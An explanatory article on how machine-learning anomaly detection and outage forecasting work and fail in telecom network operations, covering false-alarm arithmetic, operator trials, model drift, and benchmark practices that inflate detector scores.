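# How AI anomaly detection and outage forecasting fail in network operations, and what human review they need before use

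## What network monitoring does and where AI is used in it

Network monitoring is the continuous measurement of a telephone, mobile or internet network to find faults and restore service. Operators, the companies that run these networks, do this through a network operations centre, a team with its own systems that watches the network around the clock and responds when something breaks. Many operators now also use machine learning, software that derives its rules from past data, to flag unusual behaviour, predict outages and explain what has gone wrong. An outage is any total or partial loss of service to users, whatever its cause.

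The main reason to automate network monitoring is volume. In *A Framework for a Network Anomaly Detection Architecture* (2026), Graf, Du and colleagues argue that networks now have too many interdependent parts for people to check by hand in time, and that an operator should find an interruption before its customers do. Their examples of harm range from a missed football match to a person who cannot reach the emergency services. They work at the operator Swisscom and the French engineering school INSA-Lyon, and wrote the paper as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

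### Three kinds of telemetry

Monitoring starts with telemetry, which consists of the measurements, logs and routing messages that network equipment sends to monitoring systems. Graf and colleagues group telemetry by the part of the network's work it describes.

- **The state of the devices.** A router reports that one of its interfaces, the port where a cable plugs in, has gone from "up" to "down".
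- **Routing.** Routers tell one another which destinations they can reach. When a router withdraws a route, its neighbours learn that it no longer offers a path to those addresses.
- **Forwarded traffic.** A router counts the packets (the small units in which data travels) that it passed on and those that it dropped in the last minute.

Device reports and routing messages show that the shape of the network has changed, while traffic counts show whether customers' data still arrives. An operator needs both because networks have spare paths, so most changes do users no harm.

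Telemetry also does not record what the operator intended. An interface that an engineer switched off for maintenance and an interface that lost its optical signal are both "down". The Swisscom design aims to distinguish those two events, but it does not consider the operator's intentions for a service, so it treats a deliberate change that interrupts the service like any other disruption.

### One failed link, from symptom to public notice

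If a digger damages the fibre between two routers, light stops reaching the far end and the interface there goes down. This is a symptom, an observed sign that something may be wrong. When one or more symptoms cross a set threshold, the monitoring system sends operators a notice, called an alarm. The IETF glossary *Some Key Terms for Network Fault and Problem Management* (Davis, Farrel and colleagues) instead uses "alarm" for the undesirable state itself. It also warns that a value hovering around a threshold can overwhelm the people and systems handling the resulting alerts.

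A single fault usually sets off several alarms. *A YANG Data Model for Network Incident Management* (Hu, Contreras and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, describes a case where one interface fails on a router called P1. The control software receives one alarm that the interface is down, another that the routing protocol on it has stopped, and a third from the neighbouring router, P2, about its peer. It groups all three into one incident, in which a customer's private network is unavailable.

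The next step is root cause analysis, which means finding the fault that produced the observed symptoms. When a fibre is damaged, this often involves two teams, one for the optical equipment and one for the routers, each with many alarms of its own about the same event. The result goes into a ticket, which is the work order for the repair. Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off for operators that write filtering rules to control the number of tickets. Strict rules lose some tickets, while loose rules send out several for one fault. In their scheme, test equipment built into the network helps to locate the break, a person confirms the analysis, and a crew then goes out to splice the fibre.

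Service may return before anyone knows why it failed. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the light signal in a fibre returns on its own and customers are back online, but the operator still doesn't know why the signal was lost. Engineers may later trace the loss to a tiny bend in the fibre, and then have to find out what caused the bend.

The public notice comes last, and the engineering documents do not cover it. Hu and colleagues leave even the step from a network incident to a customer incident outside the scope of their draft. Someone at the operator has to write a short status summary of what is failing, where, for whom, why and until when. The original alarm supplies very little of that, since it identifies an interface on P1 but not how many people cannot make a call. If the grouping software picked the wrong router at the start, that error can carry through to the ticket, the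 crew's destination and the wording of the notice.

### The jobs given to AI, and who uses the results

AI enters this path at three points.

**Detecting anomalies.** An anomaly detector is a program that flags telemetry that differs from what is expected. For example, traffic that would be normal at noon may be suspicious at three in the morning. The detector may use rules written by engineers, statistical methods, or a model that learns the usual pattern from past data, typically without labels showing which past events were faults. All of these methods find unusual telemetry, which doesn't always indicate a fault. A concert crowd, for instance, can produce a strange traffic pattern on a network that is working properly.

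**Forecasting outages.** Outage forecasting programs estimate whether a fault is coming, so that engineers can act before it happens. Some other network forecasts predict demand. For example, the German operator O2 Telefónica (2026) describes a "Traffic Forecasting Engine" that predicts customers' data use at individual mobile sites. This helps planners add capacity but does not predict failures.

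AI is used to diagnose faults and summarise the state of the network. This covers root cause analysis and, more recently, language models that answer engineers' questions or write up incidents.

Vendors sell these functions separately or together. The US operator Verizon plans to test and deploy an anomaly detector and a "Root Cause Explainer" from the equipment maker Ericsson, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)*.

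Engineers see the outputs first and use them to decide what to repair. Managers use them to assign staff and judge how serious an incident is. Emergency services need to know where callers cannot get through. Regulators want to know how large an outage was and what caused it, and some also have powers over the tools. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), says it will use its existing powers to address security and resilience risks arising from AI in telecoms networks. The public receives outage notices. Engineers who doubt an alarm can open the telemetry behind it, but dispatchers and customers usually cannot, so any checking has to happen before the information reaches them.

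### How to count the errors

A false positive is an alarm, forecast or diagnosis of a fault where there is none. A false negative is a real fault that the system did not report. Counting either requires the ground truth, the accepted record of which faults occurred and when.

Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks on a network and a fault is present in 100 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
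|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of examined cases that contain a fault, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real faults that the system reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real fault, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%, so more than two thirds of the alarms are false.

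Precision, the share of alarms that are real faults, depends heavily on how common faults are. If the same detector, which catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy cases, runs on a network where only 10 checks in 10,000 involve a fault, it catches 9 faults and raises about 200 false alarms. Its precision falls to roughly 4%.

Accuracy, the share of all checks that the system gets right, hides this. The detector in the table is right 97.9% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time and would miss every fault. This matters when reading the trade press. An RCR Wireless article, for example, says good AI models spot outliers "with 100% accuracy" but gives no figures for precision or recall.

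Real figures can be similar to the invented ones. In a Swisscom trial that began in December 2022 and covered 16 private-network services, Graf and colleagues counted 20 real disruptions and 52 false positives, which gives a precision of at most 28%.

The table leaves out one kind of error, in which a diagnosis correctly reports that something is broken but misidentifies what. A count of faults reported and missed does not show this.

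### How far deployment has gone in 2026

The industry measures its progress using autonomy levels defined by TM Forum, a trade association. At Level 0, people run the network by hand with some help from monitoring tools, and at Level 5 the network runs itself. The important boundary for human review is between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, according to a TM Forum report hosted by Nokia, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight. At Level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026), the software observes, analyses, decides and acts, and people help set the goal.

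An operator's "Level 4" grade applies to one task in one part of its network, so announcements of it are easy to misread. The Australian operator NBN Co earned the grade in June 2026 for maintaining service quality on its fixed wireless network, where certain weather bends radio signals off course. Ericsson, which built the system with NBN Co, says that it predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". This vendor claim may not cover emergencies, which are unlikely to follow that flow. By June, TM Forum had validated 40 Level 4 results at 17 operators.

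Estimates for whole networks are much lower, and they vary. TM Forum's March 2026 report, summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and 21% of its survey respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall. The consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum on the scoring, places most operators at Level 1 to 2 across everything they run, with an average of 2.7 for the fault-management tasks they have chosen to assess. Fierce Network also cites an Accenture study that found 79% at Level 0 or 1. Part of the variation comes from the scoring, since operators mostly rate themselves and TM Forum has found its own scoring tool too subjective. The lower figures are probably the safer guide to how the average operator handles a typical fault.

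*Service assurance trends in the AI era* (Putcha, 2025) reports a survey of 100 decision-makers at mobile operators, conducted in June and July 2025. Of these, 77% said their company had automated more than half of its service assurance processes, which keep a service at the quality customers expect. In addition, 59% reported using AI to predict faults, 55% for root cause analysis and 39% for closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own findings.

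There are reasons to read those numbers cautiously. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body, ran the survey with RADCOM, which sells assurance software. "Automated" can also mean an old script written by an engineer rather than AI. Some of the answers seem inconsistent, too. Nobody chose the option of making no use of AI in assurance or the network, yet 18% said elsewhere that they do not use AI to generate network and customer insights. Only 41% had a data system connecting all their departments, which seems necessary for diagnosing problems that span several parts of the network.

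Other GSMA Intelligence data point to a smaller role. Powell and Tiller report in *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality* that 16% of operators' AI deployments target the network, with most of the rest in customer service and business functions. Both findings can be true, since an operator with one fault-prediction tool and five customer chatbots counts as a user of AI for fault prediction. Neither figure shows how much of the network such a tool covers or how often anyone acts on its output.

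O2 Telefónica's Network Operations Agent (NOA), announced in March 2026, is a good example of the assistants that operators are giving their engineers. It is a generative AI system that engineers and service managers can question in ordinary language. It analyses network data, suggests diagnostic steps and points to fixes that worked in similar cases. O2 Telefónica expects NOA to raise the share of tickets that software handles from start to finish, and aims for Level 4 by 2030. The company's technology chief promotes it as "an all-knowing colleague", but the announcement includes no figure for how often its answers are wrong.

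Some operators describe systems that already take action on the network. Deutsche Telekom says its RAN Guardian Agent finds performance anomalies in the mobile network and starts corrective action autonomously. T-Mobile US says its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. Both are the companies' own accounts. For the industry as a whole, TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, from November 2026, describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions. It describes making and carrying out decisions without people as a longer-term ambition.

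Operators are under pressure to reduce human involvement. In November 2026 Vodafone Germany announced that it would use AI to analyse network disruptions and develop solutions, as part of a restructuring that removes about 2,300 jobs over two financial years, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)*. The cuts are company-wide, including sales and customer service, and the announcement does not include a figure for the operations centre. For now, people remain involved in the parts of the process that are hardest to automate. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed human reviewers from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

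## How anomaly detectors raise alarms, and why many are false

Most anomaly detectors follow the same steps, whether engineers wrote their rules or a model learned them from past data. A false alarm can start at any step, including some that come before the model.

### From telemetry to alarm

Anomaly detection starts with collecting measurements and adding them up. *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks* (du Toit, Fita and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at the South African operator Vodacom. Each element of the core network (the central equipment that links mobile sites to the internet) counts the data it carries, and the monitoring system totals these counts by region every 15 minutes. Totalling keeps the volume of data manageable but hides detail, so a region's total can fall because customers have lost service or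 because one machine failed to send its count.

The detector then needs a baseline, which is the value to expect. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as 300 gigabytes in 15 minutes for a region, with an alarm whenever traffic falls below it. Another is the traffic at the same time last week. A learned baseline predicts the traffic from the hour, the day of the week, public holidays and the time of the month, since usage tends to rise when a new billing cycle starts. On Vodacom's data, the best baseline that du Toit and colleagues tested was off by 4.8% on average.

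The gap between the observed and expected values becomes a score. A simple version is:

score = |observed − expected| ÷ typical prediction error

If a model predicts 500 gigabytes of traffic, is usually off by 25, and the counters show 400, the difference of 100 is divided by 25 to give a score of 4. Dividing by the typical error puts a busy city and a quiet valley on the same scale. Some detectors also record whether traffic was above or below the prediction, because a shortfall is more likely than a surplus to indicate a failure.

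Next, the detector compares the score with a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, usually without a reliable list of past faults to test it on. Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks*. Their detector, C-MTAD-GAT, comes from the Norwegian operator Telenor and its research partners. They measure the model's errors on a stretch of data that they kept out of training, and fit an exponential curve to them. If the average error is θ, the threshold is

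τ = −θ ln(1 − p)

where p is the share of ordinary errors that should stay below the threshold. With p at 99.9%, the threshold is 6.9 times the average error.

This choice also determines roughly how many ordinary readings the detector will flag. Malacarne and colleagues describe core network data from two machines, each with 205 counters read every five minutes, which makes about 118,000 scores a day. With p at 99.9% (an illustrative value), the detector would flag about 118 of them on a day when nothing was wrong. Raising the threshold reduces that number but misses more real faults. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) shows the same trade-off in cloud computing, where low thresholds sharply increased false alarms and high ones missed real anomalies.

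The last step groups related flags into one alarm. In the Swisscom design, a problem that lasts through several checks should produce a single notification that the system keeps updating. The design also combines different checks on the same service into a "concern score" from 0 to 100, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

*Incident Post mortem Network Anomaly Detection Analysis* (Du and Graf, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when a configuration change at Swisscom caused a routing loop on 42 customer networks. In the loop, routers kept announcing and withdrawing the same routes. The checks for route updates, route withdrawals and lost routing neighbours scored 99 or 100, but the traffic checks scored 19 or less because customers' packets were still arriving. The overall concern score was 37, and the system raised an alert.

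Engineers analysed the alert more than six hours after the change and found a real fault that had not interrupted any service, so they left the repair until the next day. They labelled the alert as correct. The same alert would have been a false positive if the alarm had been meant to report outages, so any count of false alarms depends on what the alarm is meant to report.

### Global, contextual and collective outliers

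Graf and colleagues divide unusual readings, or outliers, into three types.

- A global outlier is outside the whole range of past values. If a router normally drops between 0 and 10 packets a minute and suddenly drops 1,000, a fixed limit will catch it.
- A contextual outlier is a value that is normal in general but wrong for the time or place. If a failure halves a region's traffic at the evening peak, the remaining traffic may still be higher than on an ordinary night. A fixed limit misses this, while a baseline that takes account of the hour can catch it.
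- A collective outlier is a set of readings that are unremarkable on their own but not together. For example, a small rise in dropped packets, a route change and an interface going down may all affect the same router and the same customer within a minute. To find this, the detector needs an accurate model of which equipment serves which customer.

Harmless events can produce the same patterns. A public holiday or a change in tariffs makes traffic unusual for the time of day, and planned maintenance can change routes and interfaces at the same time.

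### Why rare faults lead to mostly false alarms

A detector's precision falls as faults become rarer, and the effect is severe on a large network. Suppose an operator monitors 13,000 services and checks each one every five minutes. Each service is then checked 288 times a day, so the detector makes 3,744,000 decisions a day. The error rates and number of faults below are assumed for illustration.

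If the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of healthy checks, it raises about 374 false alarms a day. If five disruptions occur a day and the detector catches 90% of them, it raises 4.5 true alarms on average, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

Even if the detector caught every disruption, only five of its 379 alarms would be real, which is still about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the operator would have to reduce false positives to about one in every 830,000 healthy checks.

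The same arithmetic applies to detecting cyberattacks. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) gives the example of a company network with 50,000 traffic flows an hour. A false positive rate of 5.5% would produce about 2,750 false alerts an hour, and a rate of 2% would still produce about 1,000.

The calculation for the 13,000 services simplifies by treating every check as a separate alarm. In practice, a reading that looks odd at 10:00 often still looks odd at 10:05. If each false alarm lasted an hour and the system grouped that hour's 12 checks into one notification, the 374 flags would become about 31 alarms, and about 13% of all alarms would be real. But grouping by service does not help when false flags arrive across many services at once. For example, if data for the whole network arrives late, thousands of services can appear to lose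 traffic at the same moment.

### What caused the false alarms at Swisscom

Graf and colleagues give two causes for the 52 false positives in Swisscom's trial on 16 services. In some cases, the database that stored the measurements had temporarily fallen behind, so recent traffic seemed to be missing. In others, the system did not yet have a suitable profile of the customer's traffic, so the detector compared that traffic with the previous week's even though the comparison did not apply.

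These failures came from rule-based checks rather than a learned detector. *Practical Anomaly Detection in Internet Services* (Huang Feng, Francois and colleagues, 2024) describes the Swisscom system as a set of rules modelled on how engineers inspect the data. The rules compare traffic with a week earlier and look for sudden increases in dropped packets or withdrawn routes, among other signs. Machine learning has a supporting role. *Daisy* (Huang Feng, Francois and colleagues, 2023) describes a clustering program that sorts customers into profiles, such as those with steady traffic and those with a daily cycle, and each profile gets its own set of checks.

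The lesson also applies to learned detectors, because both causes lie in the data that rules and models depend on. If measurements arrive late, traffic will also appear lower than a learned model predicts. Like the comparison with last week, the model also relies on past traffic resembling current traffic.

The trial also shows how much evidence a typical disruption leaves. The system monitored six parameters for each service:

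| Parameters that recognised the disruption | Disruptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 |

The draft counts 20 disruptions, but the published breakdown adds up to 19. None of those 19 triggered more than four of the six parameters. Requiring several parameters to trigger before raising an alarm could reduce false alarms, but requiring two would have missed 3 of the 19 disruptions, and requiring three would have missed 11. Graf and colleagues do not break down the 52 false positives in the same way, so it is unclear how many either rule would have removed.

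These figures also give no recall, because they exclude disruptions that the system missed. Some detections may have come after the event. By July 2023, the project had detected six outages in production data, three of them by replaying stored data rather than through live monitoring.

In June 2024 Swisscom deployed a new version, still a proof of concept, that monitors over 13,000 services at once. It analyses data on arrival instead of querying a database at intervals, which should help with the late data. Better customer profiles are still in development. The draft gives no false positive count for the larger system. At the trial's rate per service, 13,000 services would have produced about 42,000 false alarms over the same period.

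### Fixed thresholds and learned baselines

There is a strong case for using learned detectors instead of fixed thresholds. Du Toit and colleagues tested both on Vodacom's traffic records, using the operator's incident records as the ground truth. They fed the data to each method in time order so that no method could use future data.

In their own design, a model first predicts normal traffic for each 15-minute interval. A classifier then takes as input the gap between predicted and measured traffic, and the number of network elements and access points (gateways to the internet or to company networks) that reported data. These numbers matter because missing counts look like an outage. One modern network function can consist of dozens of virtual machines, each with its own counter, so a monitoring fault can remove dozens of counts while customers notice nothing.

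| Method | Normal intervals wrongly flagged | False flags per region per day | Failure intervals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 20.12% | 19 | 1% |
| Learned baseline with a threshold | 0.64% | 0.6 | 2% |
| Linear model, one stage | 0.04% | 0.04 | 23% |
| Linear model, two stages | 0.38% | 0.4 | 65% |
| Neural network, one stage | 8.28% | 8 | 90% |
| Neural network, two stages | 2.71% | 2.6 | 96% |

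The first column of figures is from du Toit and colleagues, and the other two are approximate calculations from their results. They average both recall and precision over failures and normal intervals, which makes every method look better at identifying failures than it was. The 74% precision they report for the two-stage linear model implies that only about half of the intervals it flagged were real failures. For the two-stage neural network, the share was a little over a quarter.

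The fixed threshold raised false alarms in the early morning, when traffic is always low, and missed failures at busy times. Replacing it with a learned baseline reduced false alarms by a factor of about 30 but found hardly any more failures. The classifiers accounted for most of the improvement in finding failures. Their two-stage versions best balanced false alarms against missed failures because they used both the predicted traffic and the reporting counts.

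These results come from recorded data, not live use. With constant adjustment by engineers, a fixed threshold would probably have caught more than 1% of the failure intervals, but that is a lot of work across many regions. A three-hour failure also covers 12 intervals, so a detector can miss some of them and still catch the failure. Even so, the gap is large enough that a fixed limit on total traffic looks like a poor choice for a network with strong daily cycles.

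Rules written by experts can do much more than set a fixed limit, and an engineer can read them to find out why an alarm went off. They can also cover cases that a model handles badly. *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a learned detector that treated it as a sign of stability when routers suddenly stopped sending messages during a major outage. A simple rule could raise an alarm when messages stop.

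Models are better at finding combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, and they may also save engineers from maintaining thousands of separate limits. But a model's alarms are harder to explain, and an explanation that another program produces afterwards may not match how the model reached its decision. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that such explanations disagreed with the detector on up to 7% of traffic flows. They instead propose a model that produces readable rules, such as an average packet length between 430 and 610 bytes. Their system detects attacks, but the same approach could also be useful for outages.

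### C-MTAD-GAT in a live mobile network

C-MTAD-GAT, one of the better-documented learned detectors in live use, runs on the core network of a national mobile operator. It takes in about eight hours of readings, reconstructs them, and forecasts the next four and a half hours. Its anomaly score is the average of the reconstruction and forecast errors. It learns without labelled faults, which operators rarely have enough of.

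Malacarne and colleagues describe several alarms that engineers found useful. In one case, visiting customers from foreign networks were triggering failed requests because of a configuration problem, which engineers corrected before customers complained. In another, new equipment was cutting off calls earlier than the old equipment had. The detector also flagged a surge after a public warning, when many people woke their phones at once and overloaded part of the network.

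In one case, engineers had deliberately configured the network to reject certain requests sooner. The detector flagged the resulting increase in rejections, although nothing was broken. Engineers still can't safely ignore every alarm during planned work, because Swisscom (2024) found that three earlier maintenance windows had also affected service.

The engineers who used C-MTAD-GAT cared more about whether an alert led to a useful finding or decision than about its accuracy. They accepted a precision of 60–70% if the false alarms were easy to inspect. Even this precision is hard to reach. Swisscom's first trial reached at most 28%, and the two-stage linear model on Vodacom's data reached about 50%.

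We don't know whether C-MTAD-GAT meets this standard in live use, because nobody has labelled the live data in enough detail to calculate precision or recall. The developers chose the cases above as examples. On a public set of mobile network data where experts had marked 70 events, the detector raised 389 alarms and a competing model raised 567. Some of the detector's alarms covered the same event, so not all of its surplus alarms were false.

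The operator handles the volume of alarms by ranking them. The system gives each unusual reading a priority from 1 to 5 and adds up the priorities across the network. Engineers investigate when the total rises sharply and treat small, isolated peaks as background. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) reports that in electricity production, a daily ranking of the most serious deviations helped experts who had been receiving too many alarms. Ranking does not make a detector more accurate, and a real fault can still end up at the bottom of the list.

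Operators should be careful when they replace one model with another, because the new model may flag different readings. Malacarne and colleagues trained some models on a single mobile sector (the area that one set of antennas covers) and others on all of the roughly 12,000 sectors they monitored. The models predicted normal traffic about equally well, but when two were compared on the same sector, both flagged only 45–50% of the readings that either flagged. Much of this disagreement seems to come from chance in training, since the overlap ranged from about 25% to 75% depending on the random starting point. An alarm can therefore appear or disappear after retraining even if the network has not changed.

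### Drift

Operators have to retrain their models anyway because of drift, a gradual or sudden change in normal network behaviour that makes the learned baseline outdated. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In covariate drift, the distribution of the readings, P(X), changes, but the probability of an outcome y given those readings, P(y|X), stays the same. This happens when a new housing estate raises evening traffic, for example. In concept drift, P(y|X) changes, so the same reading means something different. The planned change described above caused concept drift because a rejection count that would once have suggested a fault became normal.

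*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) lists changes in how people use a service and updates to software or hardware as common causes of drift. Both are routine for a telecoms operator. Drift may account for a large share of false alarms. In the electricity deployment, most false positives came from conditions that were not in the training data. Fixed thresholds go out of date for the same reasons, so drift is not a reason to go back to them.

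The most common remedy is to retrain the model on a schedule. An operator can instead retrain it when a separate program detects drift. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a case study of forecasting computing capacity, this usually worked about as well as monthly retraining and took less time. In one case, though, the model retrained before it had enough data from after the change, and then performed poorly. Fu and colleagues update their model when its false positive rate on traffic that people have checked exceeds a set limit. This trigger is closer to what engineers care about, but it requires people to keep checking traffic.

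A third option is to update the model continuously, as du Toit and colleagues do after each 15-minute interval, but the model may then learn from bad data. They reduce this risk by skipping intervals where the measurements are unreliable, but confirmed records of failures often arrive late because engineers have to investigate first. *CAPMix* (2025) reports similar difficulties at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Fault labels there were few, late and often wrong, and detectors that assumed clean training data overreacted to harmless fluctuations.

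Slow faults are especially hard to detect because they look like drift. An ageing fibre may lose slightly more packets each week, and a model that updates every 15 minutes could adjust to the decline and never raise an alarm. Graf and colleagues exclude such gradual degradation from their design. Telemetry alone may not show whether a lasting change is a fault or the new normal, so Malacarne and colleagues leave that decision to engineers who know what has changed in the network.

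## Why test scores overstate how well detectors work

Published detectors often score above 0.9 out of 1 on public test data, but at most 28% of the alarms in Swisscom's first trial were real. Part of that gap is because faults are rare on a live network, and much of the rest comes from how researchers and vendors run their tests.

Any step in a typical test can make a detector look better than it is. Testers divide recorded telemetry into short windows, such as one minute each, and label each window as faulty or healthy. They train the detector on one part of the recording and run it on the rest. The detector gives every window an anomaly score, and the testers choose a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. They then compare the alarms with the labels and reduce the counts of matches and mismatches to a single number.

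### F1 and the detector that flags everything

The most common single number is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.5.

A useless detector can still get a respectable F1. Suppose a program flags every window. It catches every fault, so R = 1. Its precision equals the prevalence p, because a share p of the windows it flags are faulty. Putting these values into the formula gives

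F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

A program that flags every test window as faulty scores an F1 of about 0.57 when 40% of the windows are faulty, but only about 0.10 when 5% are. An F1 of 0.6 is almost worthless on the first test and a sign of real skill on the second, so readers need to know the share of faulty windows to interpret the score.

### Point adjustment

An outage usually lasts for many windows, and an operator doesn't need an alarm for each one. Researchers therefore adopted a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any window during a fault, the testers count every window of that fault as detected.

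A detector can score well under the rule by luck. In this invented example, a fault lasts from window 4 to window 7. One detector flags the whole fault and the next two windows, while traffic recovers. The other flags two windows at random.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Useful detector | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
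| Random detector | ● | | | | | ● | | | | |

Without adjustment, the useful detector has an F1 of 0.80 and the random one has 0.33. Adjustment counts the random detector's single hit in window 6 as four hits, which raises its F1 to 0.89, above the useful detector's unchanged 0.80.

Longer faults are easier to detect by chance. A program that flags 1% of windows at random has about a 60% chance of flagging at least one window in a fault that lasts 90 windows, and a 99% chance if the fault lasts 500.

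*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment, so rankings that depend on it can be wrong. Even without point adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods.

Researchers have since tried several replacements for point adjustment. Kim and colleagues proposed crediting a detector with finding a fault only if it flags at least a set percentage of the fault's windows. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes counting each fault once, however long it lasts, and setting a deadline for the first alarm. VUS-PR, the recommended measure in the large public benchmark TSB-AD, combines results across many thresholds and allows some leeway at the edges of a fault. Some papers, including *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), now avoid point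 adjustment for every method they compare, but others still report point-adjusted scores.

The replacement scores work better, provided researchers don't report only the best of many runs. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) compared detectors with no skill to six real ones on 250 recordings. With each replacement score, a single no-skill attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the recordings. But researchers often run a model several times from different random starting points and publish the best result. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the no-skill detectors came that close on 98% of the recordings under affiliation-F1, a replacement score that gives credit for alarms that are merely close to a fault.

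One remedy is to subtract what chance alone would achieve. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a correction of this form:

adjusted score = (score − random score) ÷ (perfect score − random score)

A typical random attempt in Lyu's test had an affiliation-F1 of 0.68. With this correction, a detector that scored 0.84 would drop to 0.50.

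### Training and test data from the same incident

A fair test uses incidents that the detector has not seen. If testers divide the data from a two-hour fibre cut into time windows and shuffle them at random, some windows go into the training data and near-copies go into the test data. The detector can then score well by recognising that particular fibre cut.

Overlapping windows cause the same problem. If each window holds 20 readings and starts one reading after the previous window, neighbouring windows share 19 readings. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids the overlap by starting each window where the previous one ends.

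Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured how far test scores can overstate the performance of programs that detect attacks on connected devices. Splitting the traffic at random, instead of keeping each recording session whole, raised the share of attacks caught by up to 14 percentage points. They also found that timestamps revealed the type of attack, because each type had its own recording period. One model's F1, averaged over attacks and normal traffic, rose from 92.6% to 99.3% when its input included timestamps. An outage test would have the same weakness if engineers caused all the faults of one type on the same afternoon.

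Training on earlier data and testing on later data helps, but information from the test period can still leak into the detector's inputs. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of tests on industrial control systems, warns that testers may still scale the data with statistics from the whole recording. The standard set-up for OmniAnomaly, a widely used deep-learning detector, has a similar problem. It scales the test data by that data's own minimum and maximum, according to *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026). A live detector would not have those values until the period was over.

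### Thresholds, and whether deep learning beats simple methods

Testers often try thousands of thresholds on the test data and report the one with the highest F1. An operator can't do this because future faults haven't been labelled. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) classifies this practice as data snooping.

Alves and colleagues measured how much the threshold and point adjustment matter. They used five weeks of telemetry from 28 servers at an internet company, with 38 readings a minute from each server. They compared OmniAnomaly with principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that learns which readings normally rise and fall together. They also tried averaging the 38 readings after putting them on a common scale. The table gives the average F1 across servers.

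| Scoring | OmniAnomaly | PCA | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment, best threshold for the test data | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.886 |
| Point adjustment, threshold from training data | 0.746 | 0.594 | 0.567 |
| No adjustment, best threshold for the test data | 0.312 | 0.485 | 0.414 |
| No adjustment, threshold from training data | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.217 |

The top row resembles a typical published result, and the bottom row is closest to what an operator would get. OmniAnomaly's F1 falls from 0.933 in the top row to 0.188 in the bottom row with no change to the model. Flagging everything would score about 0.08 on this data, so all three methods have some skill, but without adjustment the deep model does worse than a plain average. Unadjusted scores penalize a detector that flags each fault only briefly, which may be enough for an operator, but they also reflect how little of each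 fault OmniAnomaly flagged, about 21% of its length on average.

Other recent comparisons also favour simple methods, though not for every kind of fault. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested linear regression, which predicts each reading as a weighted sum of recent ones. It had the best average rank among 22 methods on six collections of single-measurement recordings. But a neural network called KAN-AD was better at finding faults that change the shape of a pattern over time, scoring 0.77 against linear regression's 0.48 when each fault counted once and the alarm had to come quickly.

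Newer neural methods may be starting to outperform simpler ones. In *Normality Constraint Learning* (October 2026), a simple measure of how much recent readings vary outranked sophisticated deep-learning methods, but large pretrained time-series models that the researchers had adapted to detect anomalies performed best. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that deep models also improve when researchers change how they divide the data into windows.

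Most of these tests involve detectors that learn without labelled faults. In the Vodacom test, where a classifier could learn from past failures, the neural network caught more failures than the linear model but also raised more false alarms. A buyer therefore can't assume that either type is better, and should expect evidence that a complex detector beats a simple one on the same data.

### Alarms that come too late

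A detector can score well even if its alarm arrives near the end of the outage. Using the same server data, Yugay and colleagues show how much scores fall when alarms have a deadline. TimesNet, a deep model, had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.71. Its F1 fell to 0.16 when the first alarm had to come within five readings, or about five minutes, and to 0.007 when each fault also counted only once, whatever its length. Under the same two changes, linear regression fell from 0.90 to 0.52 and then to 0.32.

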